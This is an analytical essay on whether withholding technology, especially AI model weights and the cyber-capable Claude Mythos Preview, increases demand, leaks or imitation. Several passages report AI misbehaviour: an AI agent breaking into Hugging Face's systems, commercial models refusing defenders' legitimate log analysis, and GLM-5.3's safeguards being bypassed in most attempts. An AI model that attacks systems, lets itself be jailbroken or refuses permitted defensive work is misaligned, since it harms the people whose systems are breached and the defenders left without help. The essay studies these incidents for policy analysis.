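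Those active users spent an average of 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, about half of it on Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. Fewer than 5% of them regularly visited foreign news sites, and interest in foreign news did not grow over the following months.

Chen and Yang also encouraged some of the students to read blocked news sites. For two months they sent newsletters describing the sites and how their coverage differed from that of China's own media. The newsletters had little effect on what the students read. For the next two months they added quizzes whose answers were on the front page of the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*, and paid $2.50 for a correct answer. The students started reading the site, and many continued after the payments stopped. By the end of the experiment, the encouraged students were willing to pay about a third more for uncensored access than at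 the start, and 23% of them paid to renew the tool.

The students' initial interest seems to have been low because they underestimated how much they would value foreign news until they had read some. Price and not knowing that the sites existed had little to do with it. Fear of punishment is also an unlikely explanation, because such small payments were enough to change their behavior.

One incident during the study does look like an allure effect. In April 2016 China blocked the website of *The Economist* after it criticized the country's leaders. Some of the students noticed, and according to Chen and Yang they spent significantly more time on the site as a result. The block drew their attention to the magazine without keeping them out, because they already had a way through the firewall. In this they resemble the library users who borrowed a banned novel in a state that had not banned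 it. But the students who noticed the block may have been those most interested in politics, and the articles that provoked it may have attracted them anyway.

### Withdrawing a service and withholding one

These cases suggest that people work harder to keep a service they already use than to get one they have never had. Someone cut off from Instagram loses a daily habit and access to friends and photographs, and knows that a VPN would bring them back. A student who has never read the *New York Times* has to guess whether getting access is worth the trouble. This pattern is consistent with reactance, but habit explains it just as well.

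The comparison is imperfect because the services differ in other ways. Instagram is entertaining and depends on a user's friends being there, while foreign news competes with news that is available at home. An ideal experiment would randomly withdraw a service from some people and never offer it to others. The heavy use of Google and YouTube in Beijing also shows that people may use a service a lot once someone makes access easy, even if they had not sought it out. Withholding a service may keep demand for it low, but that demand could still rise later. An outside event can also raise it, as *COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China* (Chang, Hobbs and Roberts, 2022) found for the pandemic.

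The order of events therefore matters for AI companies. A company that releases a model widely and then withdraws it, as happened with Claude Fable 5 in 2026, gives users time to learn what the model can do and build their work around it. The company should expect more of them to look for workarounds than if it had never released the model. A short free trial followed by a regional block could be worse still, because the trial would create demand for the model, as the quizzes did for the *New York Times*.

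However, an unreleased frontier model is more familiar to its potential users than foreign news was to the students. Hundreds of millions of people already use weaker models, and a programmer who relies on Claude every day can easily imagine how useful a better version would be. Such people may therefore try harder to reach a model they have never used than the Beijing results suggest. They would have few ways to do so while the model remained inside the company, because a VPN works by disguising a user's location, which doesn't help when the service is closed to the public everywhere.

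## Held-back and leaked weights: GPT-2, LLaMA and after

When a developer keeps a model closed to the public everywhere, people who want it can build something similar or obtain its weights. Several groups built copies of GPT-2 after OpenAI withheld it in 2019, and someone leaked the weights of Meta's LLaMA in 2023.

### GPT-2's staged release

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the web. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. It could write several coherent paragraphs, but even on popular topics only about half of its attempts were reasonable. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the uses that worried the company, including misleading news articles, impersonation, and automated abuse and spam. OpenAI therefore released only a much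 smaller version, with 124 million parameters, and withheld the full weights, the training data and the training code.

OpenAI knew that other researchers could reproduce GPT-2, but it hoped to initially limit the number of organizations that might publish a copy and to give AI researchers time to discuss the consequences. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model on November 5, 264 days after the announcement. In the meantime, four research organizations studied the larger versions. Researchers at one of them, Cornell University, asked people how credible they found GPT-2's writing. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the 774-million-parameter version scored 6.72. This small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the full model.

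Withholding GPT-2 attracted a lot of press attention. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* describes a flurry of stories about AI research becoming "too dangerous to release". The day after the announcement, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) reported complaints from many academic researchers that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was holding it back for publicity.

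If the publicity made GPT-2 more attractive to people who might misuse it, some of them would probably have discussed it online. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI monitored forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organizing hate movements, and found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2. The paper attributes their interest to the press coverage. But these people showed little technical understanding, and the discussions had declined by mid-May, six months before the full model was released.

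That looks like a small, brief allure effect among people with little ability to act on it. The restriction may not have caused it, since some of the coverage was about how well GPT-2 could write. OpenAI was also judging its own policy, and could watch only public discussions. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that skilled criminal groups and governments are much harder to observe, and they knew of several governments that had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

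### The students who copied GPT-2

In June 2019, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had trained his own model with 1.5 billion parameters. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy (2019) estimated that the project had taken him about 200 hours and had cost him only €600 to €800 because Google let him use its AI chips for free. He planned to publish the weights on July 1 unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to, but after talking with other researchers, he decided not to publish them.

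Leahy's model also turned out to be much worse than GPT-2, even though it was the right size and was trained on enough chips. On a standard collection of Wikipedia articles, its perplexity was 43.8, compared with 18.7 for GPT-2. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. In his *Addendum* (2019), Leahy wrote that he did not think his model was even as dangerous as the smallest version of GPT-2, which anyone could already download.

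Two master's students at Brown University had more success with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, in *OpenGPT-2*, published its weights in late August, about ten weeks before OpenAI released the full GPT-2. The students had never worked on language models before. They adapted the published code of Grover, a similar model, and estimated that the training would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, though Google provided the computing power. Their model's perplexity was similar to GPT-2's on most of the tests they ran. OpenAI's policy therefore kept a model like the full GPT-2 from the public for about 27 weeks, rather than the roughly 38 weeks (264 days) that OpenAI took to release its own.

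OpenAI's decision to withhold the full model clearly provoked this copy, since few people would spend $50,000 worth of computing to recreate weights they could download for free. Gokaslan and colleagues wrote that they set out to replicate the model because OpenAI had not released it and they wanted other people to be able to build on it. They also wanted to show how easily someone could replicate it.

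But the ability to build such models was spreading anyway. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version more than five times as large. Salesforce released a model slightly larger than GPT-2 in September. Some of the replicators might have downloaded GPT-2 instead if they could have, but companies that wanted larger models for their research would still have had reason to train them. GPT-2 was mostly a scaled-up version of a model that OpenAI had already published. Comparable models would probably have existed by the autumn of 2019 even if OpenAI had released the full GPT-2 immediately, though perhaps fewer people would have learned to make them.

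An open release would have given everyone GPT-2's weights in February, so the copies cannot have spread the weights further than that. But withholding a model can lead outsiders to publish materials that are useful for training other models. OpenAI had withheld its training data, so the Brown students assembled and published a similar collection of web pages, OpenWebText. Facebook used it to help train its RoBERTa model, and OpenAI later used RoBERTa to build a detector of GPT-2's writing.

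Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy would no longer work for GPT-2, because OpenAI had described the model and released smaller versions, and anyone determined enough could replicate the rest. They thought the staged release had mainly affected people with low or moderate skills, and they expected the skills and resources needed to use such models to keep falling. Training costs also fell quickly. By 2024, a programmer could train a model like the smallest GPT-2 for about $20 (Willison, 2024, *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*).

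When OpenAI released the full model in November 2019, it reported no strong evidence of misuse. The delay may have prevented very little harm, since the smaller versions had caused little and the full model's text was not much more convincing. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) discusses an essay by Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI at the time. Clark later compared the decision to a bet on the financial markets, where someone can be right about what will happen but wrong about when.

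### LLaMA's week behind a gate

Meta announced LLaMA on February 24, 2023, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. Researchers at universities, government agencies and nongovernmental organizations could apply to download the weights under a noncommercial license, and Meta decided case by case. By March 3, anyone could get the weights through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which people downloading a file also send pieces of it to others. Slashdot's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* quotes a Vice report that called this the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model.

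Tech Newsday's *Meta's LLaMA leaks* traces the files to "llamanon", a user of the anonymous forum 4chan, who posted them in a discussion where people tried out chatbots for role-play. Someone then proposed adding the download link to Meta's GitHub page for LLaMA, beside the application form, to "save bandwidth". Tech Newsday took this as a dig at the application process. Reactance theory would predict resentment of a gatekeeper, but an anonymous joke is weak evidence of a motive. llamanon may simply have wanted other people in the discussion to have a better chatbot.

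Meta could not undo the leak. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, users put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and Meta filed takedown requests. The requests could remove copies from a website but not from the computers of people who had already downloaded them, and BitTorrent has no central store of files to shut down.

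LLaMA also became much easier to run. One user got the largest version working on a single data-center chip, and the programmer Simon Willison ran the 13-billion-parameter version on a MacBook with 64 gigabytes of memory. Programmers did this partly by storing each parameter less precisely, which saves memory but lowers quality somewhat. Most people can't use leaked weights because they lack the expensive hardware, but once enthusiasts have a model to work on, they can reduce the need for that hardware within weeks.

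The leaked weights also made it cheap to build other models. Alpaca, the Stanford model that imitated ChatGPT for less than $600, was a version of LLaMA trained further to follow instructions. It cost so little because Meta had already paid for the far more expensive original training. Stanford had permission to use LLaMA and held back Alpaca's weights while it discussed them with Meta. But it published its training data and method, so anyone with the leaked weights could repeat the work.

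People who respected Meta's license gained much less from the leak. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, quoted in CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, said LLaMA was now "in the worst place of all", still fairly closed to the general public but open to any malicious person who looked for it. In the break-even condition, *b* (the share of would-be users stopped) had fallen close to zero for people willing to break the rules but remained higher for businesses and careful researchers.

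This was mostly a prediction, and the early examples of misuse were minor. On June 6, 2023, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023), sent Meta's chief executive a critical letter. They wrote that people were using LLaMA to automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, and that it would write a message asking for money while posing as the recipient's son, which ChatGPT refused to do. A software engineer built a LLaMA chatbot that users prompted to produce hate speech, but he said he had obtained the model legitimately, so even perfectly enforced access restrictions would not have stopped him.

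Blumenthal and Hawley called the leak predictable. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them and whether it had considered offering hosted access instead. They mainly criticized Meta for restricting LLaMA too weakly, which is different from arguing that restriction itself backfires.

In July 2023, Meta released LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, which anyone could download and most businesses could use for free. If the leak persuaded Meta to do this, it had a much larger effect than the spread of the original files. But Meta had already made most versions of an earlier language model, OPT, openly downloadable in 2022, and the senators noted that Meta's chief AI scientist considered open models important to the company's commercial success. The leak may still have made the decision easier by showing how much useful work outsiders would do on a model for free.

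Whether gating LLaMA helped depends on the alternative. It delayed public access by about a week and discouraged commercial use for a few months compared with an open release, but it led to an irreversible leak that hosted access would have avoided. The leak is therefore a strong argument against giving downloadable weights to many people and asking them not to share the files, but it is little evidence for or against withholding weights altogether.

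### Why the number of copies matters

A simple calculation shows why LLaMA's gate was likely to fail. Suppose *n* people or organizations hold a copy of the weights, and each independently has a probability *p* of leaking it over some period. The chance that nobody leaks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

One leak is enough, because everyone else can copy the file.

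| Number of holders (*n*) | Chance of a leak if *p* = 0.01% | If *p* = 0.1% | If *p* = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.04% | 0.4% | 4% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 63% | more than 99.9% |

If each person with a model's weights has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking them, a leak becomes more likely than not at 693 people. When Solaiman and colleagues shared GPT-2, they warned that each additional partner made an early leak more likely. OpenAI had only four partner organizations, so it could have tolerated a fairly high risk from each. LLaMA leaked in about a week, which suggests either that Meta had approved very many people or that some of them were much more likely than one in a thousand to share it.

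Cutting the number of holders can lower the chance of a leak even if, as critics of restriction might argue, scarcity makes a model more tempting to leak. Suppose a company cuts the number of holders from 1,000 to 50, and this makes each of them ten times as likely to leak, raising *p* from 0.1% to 1%. By the formula, the chance of a leak still falls from 63% to 39%. The smaller group would be as risky as the larger one only if each holder became about twenty times as likely to leak.

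Real holders are neither identical nor independent. A university that receives one copy may give dozens of staff and students access, so counting institutions can badly understate *n*. A company can lower *p* by choosing its partners carefully, or by putting a different hidden mark in each copy to trace leaks. These measures can help prevent a leak, but they can't recover the files after one, even if the company identifies the person responsible.

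Hosted access avoids this problem because customers never hold the weights. A company can add a million users without increasing *n*. The remaining risk comes from its staff, any partners who run the model for it, and outside thieves. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports unauthorized use of Claude Mythos Preview, but as far as outsiders know, no weights left the company.

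This protection works only while nobody outside the company has the files. Solaiman describes how Stability AI offered a hosted version of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, while it was still preparing to release the weights. The weights leaked 12 days later. Stability AI had also given copies of them to researchers, and the hosted service could not prevent those copies from leaking. The company planned to publish the model anyway, so the leak mostly made the weights public earlier than intended.

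### Leaks from companies that sold access

Weights can be stolen even when a model is on general sale. NovelAI sold subscriptions to AI tools for writing stories and drawing anime-style pictures, and anyone could sign up. In October 2022, within days of the launch of its image generator, intruders broke into the company's systems, took the image models' weights and software, and put them online. The theft is a counterexample to the idea that restriction is the main reason people leak or steal weights, since models on general sale should then be fairly safe.

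The stolen copy of NovelAI's model was attractive because it was free, had no usage limits and ran on the user's own computer. NovelAI had not told its customers that the model was too dangerous for them. The files spread widely. Hobbyists trained modified versions and blended them with other models by averaging their weights, which made the stolen material hard to recognize. Many popular anime image models of the following months were derived from NovelAI's.

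In January 2024, an anonymous user posted a language model called "miqu" that performed unusually well for a free download. People noticed that it resembled a model that the French company Mistral offered only through hosted access. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic" employee of one of its early customers had leaked an old Mistral model. Mistral had built that model by further training Llama 2, whose weights Meta had made public. Mistral had given copies to customers, so the leak came through a recipient of the weights, much as LLaMA's had.

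Mensch's description suggests excitement about the model rather than anger at a restriction, although he was speaking for the company and the employee gave no public explanation. The people who shared LLaMA offered little explanation beyond a joke about bandwidth. The Brown students, who explained themselves most fully, wanted to help other researchers and prove a point about secrecy. Some of these people plainly objected to restrictions, but that does not mean the restrictions made them want the models more. Wanting to share a good model with other enthusiasts would explain most of what they did.

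Such people have less reason to leak a model when an equally good one is free. For many purposes, a hobbyist in 2026 can download Kimi K3 instead of looking for stolen weights. But open-weight models do not reduce the value of a frontier model whose abilities they cannot match.

### Whether withholding makes weights worth stealing

A government or criminal group deciding whether to steal a frontier model's weights would weigh the cost, the chance of success and how much it would gain from a copy. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research organization RAND, mainly covers the first two. It distinguishes five classes of attackers, from amateurs with up to about $1,000 to spend to the most capable states, which might spend $1 billion on a single operation. It recommends keeping copies in a few closely monitored systems and giving fewer people access to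 them, which lowers *n* as well as making theft harder.

Their work shows how much security a company would need against each kind of attacker, but it does not test whether attackers try harder when a company refuses to sell access. Whether they do depends on what a stolen copy would add to what they can already get. Suppose, hypothetically, that an attempted theft costs $10 million and has a 20% chance of success. The attempt is worthwhile only if a copy would be worth more than $50 million to the thief. A copy might add only $30 million in value if the thief could rent the model, but it might be worth $100 million if the company sold access to nobody, so the theft would be worthwhile only in the second case.

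But a company that withholds a model can also secure it better, because running a model with no customers takes fewer machines and people. In the same example, if better security cut the chance of success from 20% to 5%, the copy would have to be worth more than $200 million to justify the attempt, and the thief would again have no reason to try.

Selling public access to a model would also do less to satisfy the most dangerous thieves than this example assumes. An intelligence agency would hesitate to send secret plans to an American company's servers, and a criminal group would want a copy without safeguards or monitoring, so both would value stolen weights highly even if they could open an account. Withholding a model should increase the incentive to steal it most for rivals and criminals who would have settled for hosted access, and those who are not well funded would struggle to break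 into a well-defended company.

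## Claude Mythos Preview, a model given only to selected defenders

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not sell to the public. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software and at writing exploits, programs that use such flaws to break into computers. Anthropic kept the weights on its own servers and gave hosted access to roughly 50 organizations that build or defend important software, through a program called Project Glasswing. It hoped these defenders would find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. The plan could fail if the defenders were too slow, or if withholding the model made other people try harder to get one like it.

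### How Anthropic released it

According to Amodei, Anthropic had its first models of this class in February (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). The public learned of them in March, when Anthropic accidentally published a draft announcement. The draft described Mythos as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*). Anthropic officially announced the model on April 7. The first partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and Anthropic offered $100 million in usage credits.

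In one of its own tests, Anthropic asked its models to write working exploits for flaws that Mozilla had already fixed in its Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model Anthropic sold at the time, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits.

Anthropic said it limited access to give software makers time to prepare, because it expected other developers, including some who might release it carelessly, to reach the same ability soon. It also said it lacked filters that could reliably stop the public from using the model for attacks. On June 2, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organizations from more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, health care and communications. It wrote that, as far as it knew, no AI developer had yet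 built safeguards strong enough for a general release. Later that month, it released models of this class to the public with stronger safeguards, but a US export order soon interrupted access to them.

Amodei counts this as a four-month delay, from February to June. The Glasswing partners had the model for only about the last two of those months, and then the public could use a safeguarded version.

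### Who asked for access

British banks wanted Mythos and had trouble getting it. Huxiu's *尖矛厚盾，偏偏不卖* (2026), an opinion article from a Chinese business site, reports that Anthropic was willing to let them try the model but the US government also vetted where it went. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, could not explain why some countries got approval faster than others.

Banks had a practical reason to ask for the model. If attackers would soon have a model that could find flaws in banking software, a bank would want to find those flaws first. JPMorganChase already had access, so its competitors may also have worried about being easier targets. Apart from what the model could do, banks may also have wanted to be among the few dozen organizations that Anthropic trusted, but their requests do not show how much that mattered. Comparing the number of applicants before and after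 the June release could help show this, because people who only wanted the distinction would have lost interest, while the rest would have kept asking for access or bought the public version.

Restriction also makes ordinary demand easier to see. If Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview in April, a British bank could have opened an account without making the news. Because Anthropic and the US government had to approve each user, the bank's wish to use the model became a diplomatic matter and a news story. A rise in reported requests is therefore weak evidence that more people wanted the model.

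Some of the attention came before Glasswing. When *Fortune* reported in March that the model existed, shares in seven cybersecurity companies fell by between 5% and 11%. Nolan explains that investors feared capable AI would reduce demand for traditional security products. Anthropic had not yet announced who would get the model, so investors were reacting to its abilities.

Withholding Mythos Preview displaced few users, because almost nobody had used it before. The bans on ChatGPT and Instagram, by contrast, took away something people relied on. Businesses moved toward Chinese open-weight models during 2026, and Chinese models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can choose among hundreds of models. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* attributes the shift mainly to price. A company that wants a cheap model to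 summarize documents would have had little use for Mythos Preview, even at a low price.

### The charge of marketing by fear

Critics accused Anthropic of seeking publicity, much as they had accused OpenAI when it withheld GPT-2. The Huxiu article concedes that Mythos was extraordinarily strong but calls Anthropic's account of the model's danger clever public relations. It quotes David Sacks, a venture capitalist and White House official, and Tae Kim, a former Wall Street analyst, who both accused Anthropic of using fear to gain an advantage from regulation. Kim linked this to the company's plans to sell shares. The article uses their remarks mainly against an essay Anthropic published in June, which proposed an option to slow AI development worldwide. In September, *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) repeated the charge, saying that Anthropic already had a marketing department,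 which "is called 'existential risk.'"

*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) answers that AI experts outside the companies are just as worried, and that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. It cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. This is good evidence that people can hold such fears without a financial motive. It doesn't help much in judging the claims about Mythos Preview, since someone can sincerely fear extinction and still exaggerate how well a particular model hacks.

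Amodei gave his own defense on October 21, in a reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. Calvin had criticized Anthropic over a draft AI law and several other matters, not Mythos. Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had made AI safer but hurt the company. On the Mythos delay, he wrote, "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that the decisions hurt the company and doubts any was a scheme, though he thinks other considerations left Anthropic little choice in several cases.

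Nobody can observe what Anthropic would have earned by selling the model in February, so the cost of restricting it is hard to check. But outsiders did confirm much of what the company said about the model's abilities. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated network that takes 32 steps to break into, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Huxiu reports that Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and that no earlier model had done nearly as well. Consistent with this evidence, Willison (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to create excitement about it, but that the caution was probably justified in this case.

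An honest warning can still work as advertising, so knowing Anthropic's motives would not tell us whether the warning raised demand. If it did, much of that demand could have gone to products Anthropic was already selling, such as Opus 4.8 and Claude Security, which uses Anthropic's public models to scan code for flaws. That would increase the company's income without giving anyone else access to Mythos.

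### The group that got in on the first day

A small group gained access to Mythos Preview on April 7, the day Anthropic announced it. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, which draws on a Bloomberg report of April 21, describes them as members of a private online chat about unreleased AI models. They got in through an outside contractor's systems, apparently with help from someone who worked there. They said they were curious, and showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access had gone beyond the contractor's systems.

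Of all the people who sought Mythos, this group comes closest to showing an allure effect. Its members had made a hobby of finding unreleased models, and Mythos Preview would have interested them less if anyone could have bought it. But any unreleased model might have attracted them, including one due to go on sale the following week. Their interest in such models also predated Glasswing, so Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview did not create that interest, although it kept the model among those they pursued.

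The incident fits the experiments on forbidden goods, since the people most drawn to a restricted product were hobbyists who seem to have planned no harm. But a criminal or a spy could have used the same weakness without telling a journalist. The group had been using the model regularly for two weeks when Bloomberg published its story. Anthropic said it was investigating "a report", which suggests that its own monitoring had not caught the group.

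Giving the model to about 50 organizations meant relying on the security of many more, because each partner had its own staff and contractors. But the group got only hosted access, which Anthropic could shut off. Unlike the people who shared LLaMA, it had no weights to pass on.

### Whether rivals moved faster

OpenAI was already moving quickly on the same abilities before Glasswing began, so it did not need Glasswing as a reason to hurry. Nolan reports that when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February, it said this was the first model it had rated as highly capable in cybersecurity and the first it had directly trained to find software flaws. On the day of Anthropic's announcement, Willison noted that GPT-5.4 already had a strong reputation for this work and that OpenAI had stronger models coming. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* lists GPT-5.5, released that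 spring, and Mythos Preview as the two models that substantially beat the institute's forecasts. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months.

The incentive to build a substitute was stronger in China, where American companies would not sell their models. Amodei said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities. Ten weeks later, the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which rivaled the best American models on important general tests. Axios presents this as a sign that an American lead can shrink quickly.

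Kimi K3 had caught up in general ability but not in hacking, the ability that Anthropic had restricted. On July 23, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint assessment, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the assessment found that Kimi K3 was the best open-weight model yet at offensive hacking tasks but was well behind the leading American models. Kimi K3 also helped with attacks without refusing.

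The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the gap. A company that trains its model on the outputs of Claude or GPT can collect millions of ordinary programming answers, but it will collect few working exploits if the public versions refuse to write them. It could collect nothing from Mythos Preview unless someone with access passed the outputs on. If distillation does explain the gap, withholding Mythos Preview slowed this way of building a substitute. But Moonshot may simply have put less effort into hacking than into other skills.

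AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. These substitutes are also cheaper. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack would cost about $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at advertised prices. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that defenders now have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

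The closed models that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro had matched by July came out no later than March, before Anthropic announced Glasswing. Open-weight developers were therefore already catching up faster with models such as Claude Opus, which anyone in a permitted country could buy, so the narrowing gap does not show that restriction spurs imitation.

A better test is whether other companies caught up with Mythos unusually fast. On August 14, the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, and by late September anyone could download it. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic study, that models with abilities similar to those of Mythos Preview had arrived. Using simple techniques, they got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. In June, Anthropic had expected many other companies to have such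 models within six to 12 months, so the first one came early.

Other evaluators rated GLM-5.3 somewhat lower. The security firm Irregular found that it completed three of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but it was still behind the leading models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from the research organization Epoch AI, placed it level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5, the version from June. Moonshot had released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November.

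The head start lasted between four and seven months from the start of Glasswing, depending on which of these models counts as an adequate substitute. AISI had found the same range for models on general sale, and in December it concluded that the gap had "broadly held". The gap should have shrunk if withholding Mythos had greatly sped up its rivals, and grown if it had greatly hindered them. Evidence from one restricted model cannot rule out smaller effects, or effects that cancelled out, such as rivals having a stronger incentive to build a substitute but fewer outputs to learn from.

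Anthropic's decision did give people in China an argument for building their own models. The Huxiu article concludes from the treatment of British banks that a country that relies on American AI can lose access at any time, and that China must keep control of its own AI. It mentions a plan by China's state chip fund to invest in the AI company DeepSeek, but does not suggest that Mythos prompted the plan.

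Z.ai also copied Anthropic's method of release. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that the company first offered GLM-5.3 only to trusted partners. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, who said that, to their knowledge, no Chinese company had publicly delayed releasing weights for safety reasons before. Amodei has long argued that Anthropic's example can lead competitors to be more careful. Z.ai may have followed that example, though it published the weights within weeks.

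### Who a restriction delays

The value of a few months' head start depends on who lacks the model in the meantime. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) analyzes this mathematically for three groups: sophisticated adversaries such as governments and organized criminals, opportunistic attackers with few resources, and the many defenders who were not selected as partners.

When a company restricts a model, each group has to wait for an adequate substitute. Commey assumes that a substitute is equally likely to turn up at any moment, at a rate of λ per year. The average wait is then 1/λ years, and the chance of having a substitute after *t* years is

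1 − e^(−λ*t*).

If a group has several routes to a substitute, such as theft, distillation, resale and foreign models, the overall rate at which it can get one is the sum of the rates for each route, so blocking one route slows the group but does not stop it.

Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.95 per year and ordinary defenders at 0.70, so adversaries wait about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43. After one year, an adversary has a 61% chance of having found a substitute and a defender has a 50% chance. Open release on the first day would have raised both chances to 100%, helping the defender somewhat more. Commey's main point is that restriction gives sophisticated adversaries an advantage over defenders whenever the adversaries can find substitutes faster.

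Open release is not necessarily better. Opportunistic attackers have almost no way to get a substitute, so open release would raise their access from nearly 0% to 100%, a larger gain than either of the other groups would get. Restriction might therefore work very well against opportunistic attackers while leaving ordinary defenders at a disadvantage against the most dangerous ones.

In July, an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. The company's security team tried to use commercial AI models to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The models refused because the records contained real attack commands, so the team finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it ran on its own machines. OpenAI later traced the break-in mainly to one of its own unreleased research models, which it had been testing with reduced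 safeguards. Commey cautions that nobody ran a controlled comparison, so it is unclear how often such refusals happen or how much time defenders lose to them.

### How much harder adversaries might try

Commey also lets each group choose how hard to look for a substitute. Effort *e* raises its rate from a starting level λ₀ to λ₀ + *ke*, where *k* measures how productive the effort is. The effort costs *ce*²/2, so each extra unit costs more than the last. If having the model is worth *v* per year, and the group discounts the future at a rate ρ, its best choice satisfies

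*ce* = *vk*/(λ + ρ)².

The left side is the cost of slightly more effort, and the right side is the benefit. The benefit falls as λ rises, because someone who will get a substitute soon anyway gains little by hurrying.

An allure effect would increase *v* in this formula. Commey leaves how effort responds to stricter restriction for future work, but his formula allows a rough answer. Suppose that an adversary's whole rate of 0.95 comes from its own effort, and that ρ is 0.35, as in Commey's example. Doubling the value of the model then raises the rate by roughly a third, to about 1.25. To double the rate, the value would have to rise about sixfold. If some of the rate comes from events that the adversary does not control, such as another company's release, the response is weaker still.

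The allure effect would have to be extraordinarily large to make a government value a hacking tool six times as much. But the value of an independent copy could rise that much because criminals who would have rented the model no longer can.

### Whether defenders finish first

For a defender-first window to help, the selected defenders must deploy their fixes before an adversary gets a substitute and before the window ends. Suppose they complete a typical deployment at a rate of μ per year. The chance that they do so in time, in a window of τ years, is

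μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

The first part is the chance that the defenders would beat the adversary if they had unlimited time. The second is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

Commey sets μ at 2.5, so an average deployment takes almost five months. With λ at 0.95, a four-month window succeeds about 50% of the time. If the restriction made adversaries try hard enough to double λ, the chance would fall to about 44%. The table also includes other deployment speeds and a case in which no adversary finds a substitute.

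| Adversary's rate (λ) | Slow deployment (9.6 months on average) | Commey's figure (4.8 months) | Fast deployment (2.4 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no substitute) | 34% | 57% | 81% |
| 0.95 | 30% | 50% | 72% |
| 1.9 (doubled) | 26% | 44% | 65% |

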